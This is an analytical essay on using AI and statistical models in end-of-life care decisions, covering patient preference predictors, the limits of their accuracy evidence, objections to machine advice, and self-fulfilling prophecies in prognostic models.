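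Brender, Smith and Block (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Speak for Incapacitated Patients at the End of Life?*, propose searching recorded consultations and a patient's digital traces for evidence of what she would want. This evidence is presumably for the relatives and doctors who have to decide. Suppose Alice lost consciousness soon after telling Bob about her granddaughter. Rid and Wendler's model would have no entry for the granddaughter's birth, but a search of the recording could find what Alice said about it. Her family could then read her words and decide how much weight to give them.

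In *Should Artificial Intelligence Provide Input in End-of-Life Decision-Making?* (2025), a reply to critics, the three San Francisco doctors recall that they were "deeply skeptical" at first. They say an unpublished version from 2019 argued against using AI for such decisions because computers are not moral agents. A professional society in Italy has rejected their proposal, as has the linguist Emily Bender in *Medical Science Shouldn't Platform Automating End-of-Life Care*.

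### Tests so far

The first test, in 2007, used a rule simple enough to apply without a computer. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will not want it otherwise. Shalowitz and colleagues based the rule on surveys of Americans. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

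Shalowitz and colleagues then applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The rule contains nothing about the individual patient, not even her age, yet it did as well as people who knew her. They had to leave out scenarios that the rule didn't cover, and they think the remaining ones were easier for both the rule and the surrogates. They also had to interpret phrases such as "unlikely" where a scenario gave no figures.

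In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first preference predictor to use machine learning. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to try to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The participants were all over 50, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*. One model used demographic facts, another used facts that hospital records would probably contain, and a third used fuller information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test.

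The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. How impressive this is depends on what share of the participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% had wanted it, a doctor who assumed that everyone did would have been right 65% of the time, and the best model would have added fewer than six correct predictions per hundred people. The study also covers only one yes-or-no question, which people answered in a survey rather than in an intensive care unit.

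There is much less evidence about language models. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet finished or formally tested their own prototype. They cite a proof of concept by Nolan and colleagues, *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), in which language models made medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and profiles of patients' values. Those models were given the values, whereas a preference predictor has to infer them.

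Earp and colleagues also rely on work by scientists at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model imitate each of them. The imitations scored about 85% on questions from a general survey of social attitudes. Earp and colleagues say that about 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

That comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to the participants' own consistency. People who retake a survey after two weeks change some of their answers, and the imitations matched the participants' answers about 85% as often as the participants matched their own. If the participants repeated 80% of their answers (an invented figure), the imitations would have matched 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the answers, the same as the surrogates' score in the 2006 review. Even then, the two scores would not be strictly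 comparable, since many survey questions offer more than two answers.

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a research fellow in surgery at Harborview Medical Center (UW Bothell, *Creating digital familial bonds after life*), is working towards "AI surrogates" at the University of Washington. An *Ars Technica* feature, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025), describes models that predict a patient's choice from the severity of her injuries, her medical history, her earlier medical choices and demographic facts. Ahmad had spent most of that year in what he called the conceptual phase. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it, and he hopes eventually to be right about two-thirds of the time. Relatives are already about that accurate, so the main benefit would be to patients without relatives.

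Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor 18 years after the first proposal. They attribute this to the design of predictors as elaborate copies of advance directives, which give a few general preferences regardless of the setting or the time available. They would rather design a system for one kind of decision, such as what to do in the first days after a severe brain injury.

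Clinicians recognise the problem that predictors are meant to solve. Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues interviewed staff at a university hospital about how they decide whether to attempt resuscitation (*AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, 2022). The staff said they knew too little about patients' wishes, had too little time and let personal bias affect their decisions, and they were fairly open to help from AI. German anaesthetists and internists in a study that Earp and colleagues cite were more hesitant, partly because they feared that such a system could not provide explanations and would miss what was individual about a patient.

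In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, provided they stayed in charge of the decision. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Some surrogates worried that predictors might serve as an excuse to deny expensive care. That would be disguised rationing, since a hospital that did not want to pay for a treatment could tell a family that their mother would not have wanted it.

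### Statistics about other people

Even a very accurate predictor might rely on the wrong kind of evidence. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary woman in a coma after a car accident. She had registered with a program called CareDecider and told it she was strongly religious. In its database, 97% of strongly religious people want life-prolonging treatment in all circumstances. Partly for this reason, CareDecider reports 94% confidence that she would want tube feeding and other aggressive treatment, although she never said so.

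The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that such predictions raise what lawyers call the problem of naked statistical evidence. In a standard example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 10 have bought tickets. Any one spectator is 99% likely to have got in without paying, yet most people think a court should not make him pay damages on that evidence alone. They would accept the word of a witness who saw him climb the fence, even though witnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time. Sharadin concludes that if bare statistics are not good enough for the court, we should also worry about using them to decide how to treat an incapacitated patient.

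One explanation for why the witness's evidence counts for more is that it depends on what this man did. If he had bought a ticket, she would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the 99% figure would have been the same. The patient's religion is like the 99% figure. If she were one of the 3% of strongly religious people who would refuse treatment in some circumstances, her database entry would be the same, but a talk with her sister about comas would probably have gone differently.

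The comparison fails in one respect, because a court can safely default to dismissing the case, but doctors have no safe default. Even if they ignore the statistics, they choose for her whether they stop tube feeding or continue it. When nobody has better evidence, ignoring a strong correlation only makes it more likely that she gets the treatment she would not have wanted. This is a good reply for a patient without relatives. If her sister does remember that talk, the doctors have two kinds of evidence, and it isn't obvious that they should follow the one with the higher percentage.

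On a strong version of Stephen John's view, evidence about the individual isn't enough, and people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered herself. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a double standard. It helps a surrogate to know from a recent conversation that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his faculties, even if nobody knows why he felt that way. Patients often can't explain their preferences either. This seems right as a reply to John, but it doesn't answer Sharadin, because this surrogate is reporting something that Grandpa said.

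The personalised predictor is a better answer to Sharadin. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) explains that people proposed it because decisions should reflect a patient's own values rather than her race, age or income. Earp and colleagues give the example of an email from a man called John, whose friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. If a predictor pointed to this email, his family could read it and consider whether he still felt that way.

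But a language model first learns patterns from text by a vast number of other people. Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in that text. Its prediction for S would then be no more specific to her than a demographic average, even though the model was trained on her emails. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem for experiments to settle. The experiments would also bear on Sharadin's objection. Developers could replace S's writings with those of a woman of the same age and background who wanted the opposite treatment, and see whether the prediction changed.

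Funer and Hempeler, in *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* (2026), object even to a prediction that passed this test. They argue that a decision for a patient is legitimate if it follows a will that the patient formed and expressed, and that a prediction can only "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship". They would use predictors at most as a secondary aid when nobody has any idea what the patient wanted. Their objection is a good reason to put a clear directive ahead of any prediction, and Earp and colleagues intend their predictor for patients whose directives do not settle the matter. It is a weaker reason to prefer relatives to a predictor, since the patient didn't author a relative's guess either.

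The remaining disagreement is partly about where to spend money. One critic, Mertes, thinks advance directives would serve the same purpose more simply. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have not persuaded enough people to write them, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning affects end-of-life decisions.

A compromise would be to use the predictor earlier. Ballantyne and Style suggest that it could draft a directive while the person can still read and correct it. McElfresh and colleagues describe a program that uses its model only to choose which questions to ask. For example, a man whose lung cancer is in remission says that his preferences would not change if he had a year to live, and the program then asks whether they would change if he had a month. His doctors see his answers but no prediction. In both cases the patient makes the decision,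 which meets Funer and Hempeler's objection, but neither approach helps someone who is already unconscious.

### Preferences that change

A predictor may be right about what a patient wanted when she last spoke about it and wrong about what she would want now. A commonly quoted figure is that roughly 30% of patients' preferences about such treatment are unstable, meaning that people answer differently when researchers ask them again. The figure varies with how long the researchers wait and whether the patient has become more ill. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) contains a similar number, 30.2%, but this is the agreement that one study found between the care patients said they wanted and the orders in their medical records.

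If 30% of people really change their minds, predictions go out of date quickly. The best Swiss model was right about 70.6% of the answers people had given. Suppose that 30% of these people later change their answer, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to who changes. It would then be right about their later preferences only 58% of the time:

0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3 = 0.58

But some of those people may have had the same preference all along and answered a hard question carelessly. If carelessness is the only reason two answers from the same person agree just 70% of the time, each answer reflects her settled preference about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70). A husband who knew her mind perfectly would then seem to be right only 82% of the time, and the surrogates' 68% would look much better. Earp and colleagues mention that surrogates may already be about as accurate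 as anyone can be. Researchers can't test this by asking each patient only once.

Some changes in preference are predictable because people are poor at forecasting how they will feel about a disability. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes someone whose posts consistently suggest that she would rather die than live with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find their lives better than they had expected, so an accurate predictor of her choice would reproduce her mistake.

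Earp and colleagues reply that directives and surrogates have the same weakness. This is clearly true of directives, but surrogates can sometimes correct for it because they have seen how the patient has lived since. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine Ms P, whose children must decide about dialysis after she has spent almost a week on a ventilator. A predictor recommends dialysis based on her Facebook posts from three years ago. Her children know that she liked to seem happy in front of her friends, and that her life has become harder since she wrote the posts.

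Schwan, another critic, distinguishes predicting the choice a patient would actually have made from predicting the choice that best fits her values, and Earp and colleagues agree that the second matters more. Their example is a patient who always refused intravenous drugs because she was terrified of needles. Now that she is unconscious, they say, the fear is no reason to withhold the drugs.

This is sensible, but it undermines the evidence for predictors. Every accuracy figure so far measures agreement with what people said they would choose. If the aim is to find what fits a patient's deeper values, a predictor that correctly forecast her refusal of the drugs would be counted as accurate even though its advice was wrong. Somebody would have to decide which of her choices expressed her values and which expressed a fear, and they couldn't do that from a survey answer.

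### Relatives who disagree with the prediction

Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubt that it would stay optional in practice. Courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests where there is evidence of the patient's wishes, so a medical team might feel bound by a prediction that looks like the best possible evidence. A numerical answer is also attractive to people struggling with a terrible choice. Ms P's children might find it very hard to refuse dialysis after seeing a prediction that she would probably want it.

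Earp and colleagues say that families who don't want to argue with a prediction can decline to see one. They also see a benefit in disagreement. A son who has to explain why he rejects a prediction may notice that he is thinking of his own grief, or of money. But he may also be unable to put into words what he knows about his mother, and give way even though he was right.

Biller-Andorno and colleagues hold that a predictor should be shown to outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle disputes among them. Current results do not meet that standard. As with Bob's algorithm, a hospital would also need to know how often the predictor is right when it contradicts a relative before using it to decide between S's husband and her parents. When an unconscious man has no relatives, the alternative is usually a doctor's guess. Doctors seem to guess worse than relatives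 do, so even a modestly accurate predictor might do better.

Patients also care about more than accuracy. Mainz points out that a patient may have strong views about how others work out her preferences, and might object to doctors inferring them from her social media posts or demographic group. Other patients care less about who decides than about getting the treatment they want. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient would prefer.

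Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking people, while they are competent, whether they would want a chosen surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. The religious woman in the car accident had signed a form appointing CareDecider as her proxy. Doctors who continue her treatment can cite her own choice of who should decide for her, as well as the 94% prediction. S signed no such form, so her doctors would have only the prediction.

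## The view that machines should not give this advice

Suppose that researchers had tested Alice's algorithm on patients like her, and that it took her granddaughter into account and gave Alice good reasons for choosing palliative care. That would meet most of the objections so far. Some people would still say it should not advise her. They don't mind a machine estimating how long she will live, but they think only a person should tell her it may be time to forgo treatment.

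This view is distinct from opposition to ever stopping treatment, though the two are easy to confuse. First Things' *letting computers decide who lives and who dies* (2007) quotes Bobby Schindler, who called it "extremely irresponsible" to let machines make decisions about life and death. His sister, Terri Schiavo, spent 15 years in a persistent vegetative state and died in 2005 after doctors removed her feeding tube. Schindler thinks we have a duty to feed incapacitated people who are not dying, whatever a computer predicts, so he would presumably object just as much if a doctor or a husband advised stopping. The case against machines is more interesting when made by people who accept that stopping is sometimes right.

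### Standing behind the advice

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, consider someone who asks, "Should I turn off my father's ventilator?" They think a machine has little to offer that person, partly because they did not expect machines to reason about such questions in the foreseeable future. They also argue, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, that we should take moral advice seriously only from someone who can stand behind it, and that a machine can't.

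The prediction about reasoning has not held up well. METHAD, a system that Meier and colleagues trained on ethics cases, outputs a number for whether to continue a treatment, and language models can now write a fluent argument for either answer. But the argument about taking responsibility for advice doesn't depend on how well a machine reasons.

Sparrow and Hatherley do not explain what standing behind advice involves. If, for example, a doctor tells the son that she would turn the ventilator off, he can ask whether she would do the same for her own father. She will have to face him afterwards, and she ought to be ashamed if she spoke carelessly. He has some reason to take her seriously because she has something to lose by being wrong. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that guilt, shame and punishment make little sense when applied to a machine.

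This differs from the familiar complaint that nobody is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, which Sparrow and Hatherley reject. Doctors can't know whether a cancer will respond to a drug, but we still hold them responsible for prescribing it sensibly. Similarly, they say, the designer is responsible for how an AI system performs, the doctor and hospital share responsibility for using it, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output.

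Bob can therefore defend his reliance on a system with a good record. But his own judgment favours chemotherapy, so if Alice asks whether he thinks she should give up her best chance of meeting her granddaughter, he has to say no, which leaves nobody to defend the advice itself.

If the system instead gave Bob an argument that changed his mind, he could recommend palliative care and defend it as his own opinion, as he might after reading a journal article. Someone who accepts Sparrow and Hatherley's argument can therefore let machines give doctors reasons, as long as no doctor passes on a verdict he doesn't agree with.

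Advice can also be useful when nobody is accountable for it. An essay by someone long dead might settle a patient's mind about dying, and an argument is sound or unsound whoever wrote it. If Alice can judge the machine's argument for herself, it is hard to see why its author must be capable of shame. The requirement makes more sense when she relies on her adviser's judgment. If a doctor says "I have looked after many people at this stage, and I think you have been through enough", he has hardly given her an argument, and Alice would take the advice seriously because of who said it.

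Sparrow and Hatherley object to machines advising on questions about ends, such as whether to pursue a longer life at the risk of losing one's dignity, where people disagree about what a better result would be. They do think that doctors will have a duty to defer to a machine once it gets better results for patients at the same task.

### The conversation as part of the care

Many people who work with the dying see Bob's conversation with Alice as part of her care. If it is just a way of delivering a recommendation, it matters only that the recommendation is good and that she understands it. Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, in *Recognising dying*, call recognising that someone is dying "a profoundly human act". They accept that AI may help clinicians to predict dying and prompt them to act sooner, but say that it can't interpret what approaching death is like for a particular person. A Christian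 bioethicist writing for AI and Faith similarly worries that algorithmic forecasts and assisted-dying laws may reduce death to "a managed outcome".

In *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) instead use Jeremy Bentham's hedonic calculus, which adds up the pleasures and pains an act produces, to examine whether doctors should disclose this kind of news. By that method, an automated message would have been at least as good as a talk with Bob if it left Alice and her family feeling no worse.

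*Beyond the Algorithm*, which is about clinical care in Africa, uses the term "moral residue" for what such a calculation may leave out. A decision can be justified and still leave an obligation unmet. Palliative care might be the right choice for Alice, but a hospital that told her so by automated message might still have wronged her, because somebody should have sat with her.

Sparrow and Hatherley admit that a patient might reasonably prefer a cold machine that would cure her to a kind doctor who might not. Alice doesn't have that choice, because no treatment will cure her. Better advice can help her only a little, and attention and company are a larger share of what her doctors can still give. The argument that conversation is part of care is therefore stronger at the end of life than in most of medicine.

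But it shows only that somebody should talk with Alice. Bob could read the algorithm's output and then have the conversation himself, and he might even have more time for it. Stanford Medicine's *Compassionate intelligence* describes a palliative care doctor who spends less time reviewing records and more with patients now that he uses a program to predict which patients will die within 12 months. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that this will be typical. Hospitals can count the patients they treat much more easily than they can measure care, so they may use the hours saved to see more patients. The Stanford account is a university magazine's description of its own hospital's project, and Sparrow and Hatherley are predicting how hospitals will behave, so neither settles whether doctors will generally have more time for each patient.

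Patients seem to accept some uses of algorithms. Most of the Canadian patients and caregivers in *Patient and caregiver perspectives on early identification for advance care planning* supported a program that would search medical records for people at risk of dying. They saw it as another tool for their doctor and worried mainly about who else would see the results. But this program would identify patients for doctors to talk to, and people might feel differently about one that advises stopping treatment.

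Refusing machine advice also has a drawback where no doctor is available. Rebecca Brendel, director of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, points out in Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that AI could help care for people who have no doctor within a day's travel. If they have to wait to talk to a person, they may get neither the conversation nor the advice.

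### What delegation does to doctors

Even if the algorithm did Alice no harm, relying on it might harm later patients by weakening their doctors' skills. *Relational–temporal dignity at the end of life* warns that clinicians may become supervisors of machine recommendations and lose the practical judgment they need with dying patients. Sparrow and Hatherley describe three ways this could happen: individual doctors may fall out of practice, new doctors may never learn the skill, and the whole profession may eventually forget it.

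Bob trained without the algorithm, so he has a view about chemotherapy and can tell Alice that he disagrees. A doctor who had always used it might never have had to work out what to say to a woman who wants six more months, and so would have no view of her own to weigh against the recommendation. Hospitals that count on doctors to catch bad advice may therefore be relying on a skill that the system is weakening.

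Sparrow and Hatherley accept that doctors have always lost skills as medicine improved. They think a loss matters if the machine might fail, or if exercising the skill is valuable in itself. Few patients would mind if doctors became worse at estimating survival by looking at a patient, if a reliable program did it instead. The ability to talk with someone about her death is harder to give up, because a program that produces a recommendation replaces only part of it.

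This argument is a prediction about doctors, and the opposite could happen. A program that flags patients who are likely to die soon could lead doctors to have more of these conversations and so get more practice. The danger is greater with a program that recommends a decision, since a doctor who already has an answer may see less need to ask the patient anything.

### The Italian committee's position

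*Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care. Brender and colleagues had proposed searching recorded consultations and digital traces, and the committee concluded that doctors should reject the proposal "in its current form".

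Many of the reasons for this view concern the recordings. Hospitals can't guarantee that the recordings will stay confidential for years, and patients may hold back if they know others may listen later. Alice might not tell Bob on tape that she is afraid of becoming a burden to her daughter. A transcript would also leave out her tone of voice, pauses and expression.

The committee adds that a system might give too little weight to the one conversation that matters, simply because that conversation differs from the others. Suppose Alice said at five appointments that she mainly wanted to be comfortable, and at the sixth that she would put up with almost anything to be at the birth. A program looking for the general pattern could report that she preferred comfort.

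Furlan and colleagues quote *The algorithm and the dying patient* (Giordano, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2025), which describes "a moral mismatch". Giordano, Ceccarelli and colleagues object to the assumption that moral decisions reduce to formal constraints and logical assessments, because people's ethical reasoning is interpretive and often ambiguous. This is a good criticism of METHAD, which turns a patient's autonomy into a number, but a weaker criticism of a language model, which can at least work with what Alice said in her own words. Better machines could also overcome this objection, since it concerns something machines do badly, whereas no improvement in accuracy would enable a machine to stand behind its advice.

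The committee has similar doubts about digital traces. People visit websites and join online groups for many reasons, sometimes because an algorithm recommended them. If a picture of the patient based on these traces differs from the family's account, relatives may begin to doubt what they know about the patient at a very difficult time.

A secure and accurate system would meet most of these objections, but not the committee's concern about delegation. The committee says that doctors often lack the training and time for end-of-life conversations, and it fears that such tools would leave even less time and tempt doctors to hand the conversations over. It cites a 2017 Italian law that counts the time doctor and patient spend communicating as time of care.

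The committee describes its conclusions as provisional. It calls the outright rejection of AI unrealistic and unconstructive, and encourages clinicians to help develop tools that support their relationships with patients. Even a system that only supports decisions would need auditing and clear lines of accountability, so that responsibility does not shift from clinicians and institutions to the software. The specific proposal the committee rejected concerns patients who can no longer speak for themselves. It has therefore not ruled on a recommendation to someone like Alice, though its concern about delegation would apply to her too. It also does not say what doctors should rely on instead when an unconscious patient has no directive and nobody who knew him.

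### Four uses in disputes about futility

The fullest reply to this view comes from Prince and colleagues, who think AI could help when doctors and families disagree about whether a treatment is futile. They describe four uses, all as an aid to the doctors or courts who remain responsible. Each corresponds to a way of approaching such disputes:

| Approach to the dispute | What AI would supply | What people would still decide |
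|---|---|---|
| What the patient would accept | A list of where the two sides agree and differ, with factual errors marked, or a predicted preference | Whether to follow the patient's predicted wishes |
| The chance of benefit | A prognosis | How low a chance is too low |
| Cost or scarcity | An estimate of cost against likely benefit | What a fair distribution would be |
| A fair procedure | Software that guides the negotiation, or a comparison with local opinion | The outcome, if the two sides still disagree |

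Some disputes are about facts. A family may believe that their father will probably recover, while his doctor says he has no chance. If a well-tested model puts his chance of recovery at 8%, both sides have something to correct. Prince and colleagues hope that AI would keep doctors from overstating their case and help families understand it. People who would refuse machine advice have no reason to object to this use of AI, since nobody has told the family what to do.

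Other proposals involve more judgment. Prince and colleagues suggest that a system could ration a treatment by ranking patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiplying the two ranks into a single index. If three patients had an 80%, a 78% and a 10% chance of success, their ranks would be 1, 2 and 3, so the index would count the gap between 80% and 78% the same as the gap between 78% and 10%. Prince and colleagues say that somebody must first decide what kind of rationing is defensible, but choosing how to combine the figures is already part of that decision.

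Prince and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could survey local people about when it is justified to stop treatment. A model would then compare a family's position with the answers and report whether the disagreement was reasonable, which goes much further than a forecast. In a mostly secular town, the software could label a devout family's request unreasonable, even though the same request would have passed in a town where more people shared their faith. Prince and colleagues admit that the line between reasonable and unreasonable disagreement is difficult to draw. Someone who thinks that machines should not advise on these questions has good grounds to reject this tool while accepting the prognosis.

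Prince and colleagues set conditions on all four uses. The system must be at least as accurate as the alternatives, and developers must test it with local data. Respect for patients' autonomy may rule out even an accurate system if they would rather have relatives decide for them, knowing that relatives are less accurate. Prince and colleagues also foresee that a dispute between a doctor and a patient may become three-way when the system disagrees with both. In a hospital that puts medical opinion first, they say, the system might have the most influence if it has proved more accurate. A doctor there would keep final responsibility but might find it hard to decide against the system.

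### When a forecast meets a fixed threshold

Prince and colleagues leave it to people to set any threshold for futility. But they add that if there were an agreed threshold at which professionals could withhold treatment on their own authority, AI predictions would give those decisions a more robust basis. With such a threshold in place, it becomes hard to tell a prognosis from a recommendation.

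Suppose a hospital lets its doctors stop ventilation when a model predicts that a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive is below 5%. On Monday the model gives a man a 6% chance. On Tuesday, after a blood test, it gives him 4%, so the rule now permits his doctors to stop, although nobody has reconsidered what his life is worth or what he would want. The model has produced only a prognosis, but under this rule a prognosis is very close to advice.

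Choosing 5% as the threshold is the value judgment. A hospital that chooses it is willing to treat 19 patients who die for each one who lives, and a hospital that chose 2% would be willing to treat 49.

Brendel argues that doctors can't decide what they ought to do from a survival chance below 5% alone. A fixed threshold would apply equally to the victim of a violent assault and to someone with a long illness who says that she has had a wonderful life and doesn't want to go through this again, but doctors would view the same chance differently in the two cases.

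The model's influence depends on whether a doctor may depart from the rule. If she is free to continue treatment at 4% and to suggest stopping at 6%, the threshold only prompts her to think about the case, and the model is still an aid. If she needs permission, the model's figure will often decide the matter. Its influence also depends on the law. Prince and colleagues report that a doctor in Texas who judges treatment futile may withdraw it after consulting an ethics committee, while in Canada the final authority lies with the surrogate or an independent board. The same 4% estimate could therefore settle a dispute in Texas but be only one piece of evidence in Canada.

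*Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* (Fischer, Brothers and colleagues, 2016) describes the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, which researchers developed in England in the 1990s. The program compared a patient's chance of survival with the intensity of treatment, which reflected its cost, and was meant to indicate when the cost was out of proportion. When German intensive care units introduced it, critics called it the "death computer". Supporters claimed its predictions were 99.9% accurate, but other researchers found that up to 41% of the patients it predicted would die had survived.

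René Chang, one of the program's main developers, defended it by describing how doctors should respond to a prediction of death. They should check the data for errors, then consider whether any untried treatment might make a substantial difference. If so, they should try it and watch for improvement. If not, or if the patient did not improve, they should begin discussing withdrawing treatment with relatives and staff before making a final decision. People make every decision in this procedure, so by Prince and colleagues' standard the program was an aid. But a prediction of death, unlike a probability of death, already includes a cut-off. Once the program predicted death, doctors were to discuss withdrawing treatment next unless they could find something else to try.

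A fixed rule can do harm even when no computer is involved. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, cites the Liverpool Care Pathway, a well-intentioned framework for treating dying patients that contributed to harm when hospitals applied it as a mandatory protocol. An independent review recommended replacing it with individual care. The checklist therefore requires a clinician's explicit authorisation before an AI tool starts or withdraws an end-of-life pathway. This would help if the clinician could refuse for reasons outside the protocol, but it would add very little if the clinician only confirmed that the figure is below 5%.

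Still, fixed thresholds have the advantage that two patients with the same chance would get the same treatment, whichever doctor was on duty and however forcefully their families argued. Brendel suggests that AI could help a society make its defaults explicit, such as not attempting resuscitation in certain circumstances unless the patient has asked for it. But the people who choose such a default have made the value judgment, and they should have to answer for it. The doctor at the bedside can explain to the man's daughter why the model puts her father's chance at 4%. If she replies that 4% is worth trying for, the doctor may agree, but he can't change the threshold.

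## Whether accuracy can be established when acting on the advice causes death

Bob trusts the algorithm because of its record. Researchers build such a record by comparing a system's predictions with what later happened to the patients. This works well as long as the predictions don't affect the outcome, but a prediction of death often does, because doctors who believe it may withdraw life-prolonging treatment, and the patient then dies.

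In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe Hans, a 62-year-old whose heart suddenly stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has been without oxygen and he remains in a coma. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and the doctors expect that if he ever regains consciousness, he will have a lasting disorder of consciousness and an extremely poor quality of life. They and his family decide to withdraw treatment, and he dies. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because once treatment is withdrawn Hans dies whether or not the prognosis was right. They call his prognosis a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that brings about its own fulfilment.

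### Deaths that count as correct predictions

Suppose a model flags 1,000 intensive care patients as dying, and 70% of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 800, who all die. They continue treating the other 200, and 140 of these die.

| | Patients | Recorded deaths | Deaths if doctors had treated everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment withdrawn | 800 | 800 | 560 |
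| Treatment continued | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 700 |

The hospital's records show that the model's predictions were correct for 94% of the patients it flagged. If those patients had all received full treatment, the predictions would have been correct for 70%. The difference is 240 people who would have survived, but whose deaths are recorded as correct predictions.

If doctors withdraw treatment from a share *s* of the flagged patients, and a share *d* would die even with full treatment, then

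recorded accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*

If 70% of the patients a model flags would die even with full treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment from 80% of those flagged, all of whom then die, the model's predictions of death will appear correct in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94% of cases. If only 30% would die with full treatment, the model would still score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86%. If doctors always withdrew treatment, any model would score 100%.

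Doctors kept treating patients who were expected to die according to the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, the "death computer" of the 1990s, and only because they did could researchers discover how often its predictions of death were wrong. If every hospital had stopped treatment when the program predicted death, its supporters' claim of near-perfect accuracy might have looked about right.

Forgoing treatment may have been the right decision for some of the 240 patients, who might have refused a month on a ventilator for a 30% chance of survival. But the next family will hear that only 6% of such patients survive, although 30% survive with full treatment. A man who would refuse treatment at 6% might well want it at 30%.

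The error can also grow. Doctors who see the 94% figure may become more willing to withdraw treatment, and do so for 900 of the next 1,000 flagged patients. Recorded survival then falls to 3%, below the 5% threshold in the earlier example of a hospital with a fixed rule, even though the illness is no more deadly than before.

### Ranking patients and stating their chances

Researchers usually measure a prediction model's accuracy in two ways. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. A common measure of it, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk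 of death die.

A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it reported half of each patient's true chance of survival, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But a patient with an 8% chance would appear to have 4%, and a hospital with a 5% threshold would let his doctors stop treatment. Researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination (how well a model ranks patients), according to van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

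Their main result is that discrimination can improve because a model is harming patients. In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

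Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. While the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. If it stops giving radiotherapy to the patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die and the AUC rises to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. If radiotherapy had instead been harming those patients, and 50 of them survived without it, the AUC would have fallen to 0.55. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep it when following its advice caused deaths, and might scrap it when following its advice prevented them.

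Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but in simulations the researchers found harmful models with good discrimination without having to assume extreme treatment effects.

Checking calibration would reveal the problem at first. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% now do. The usual advice for a model that has drifted is to update it with recent data. The updated model would predict 20% survival, which is correct for patients who get no radiotherapy, and the hospital would then have an even stronger reason not to give them any.

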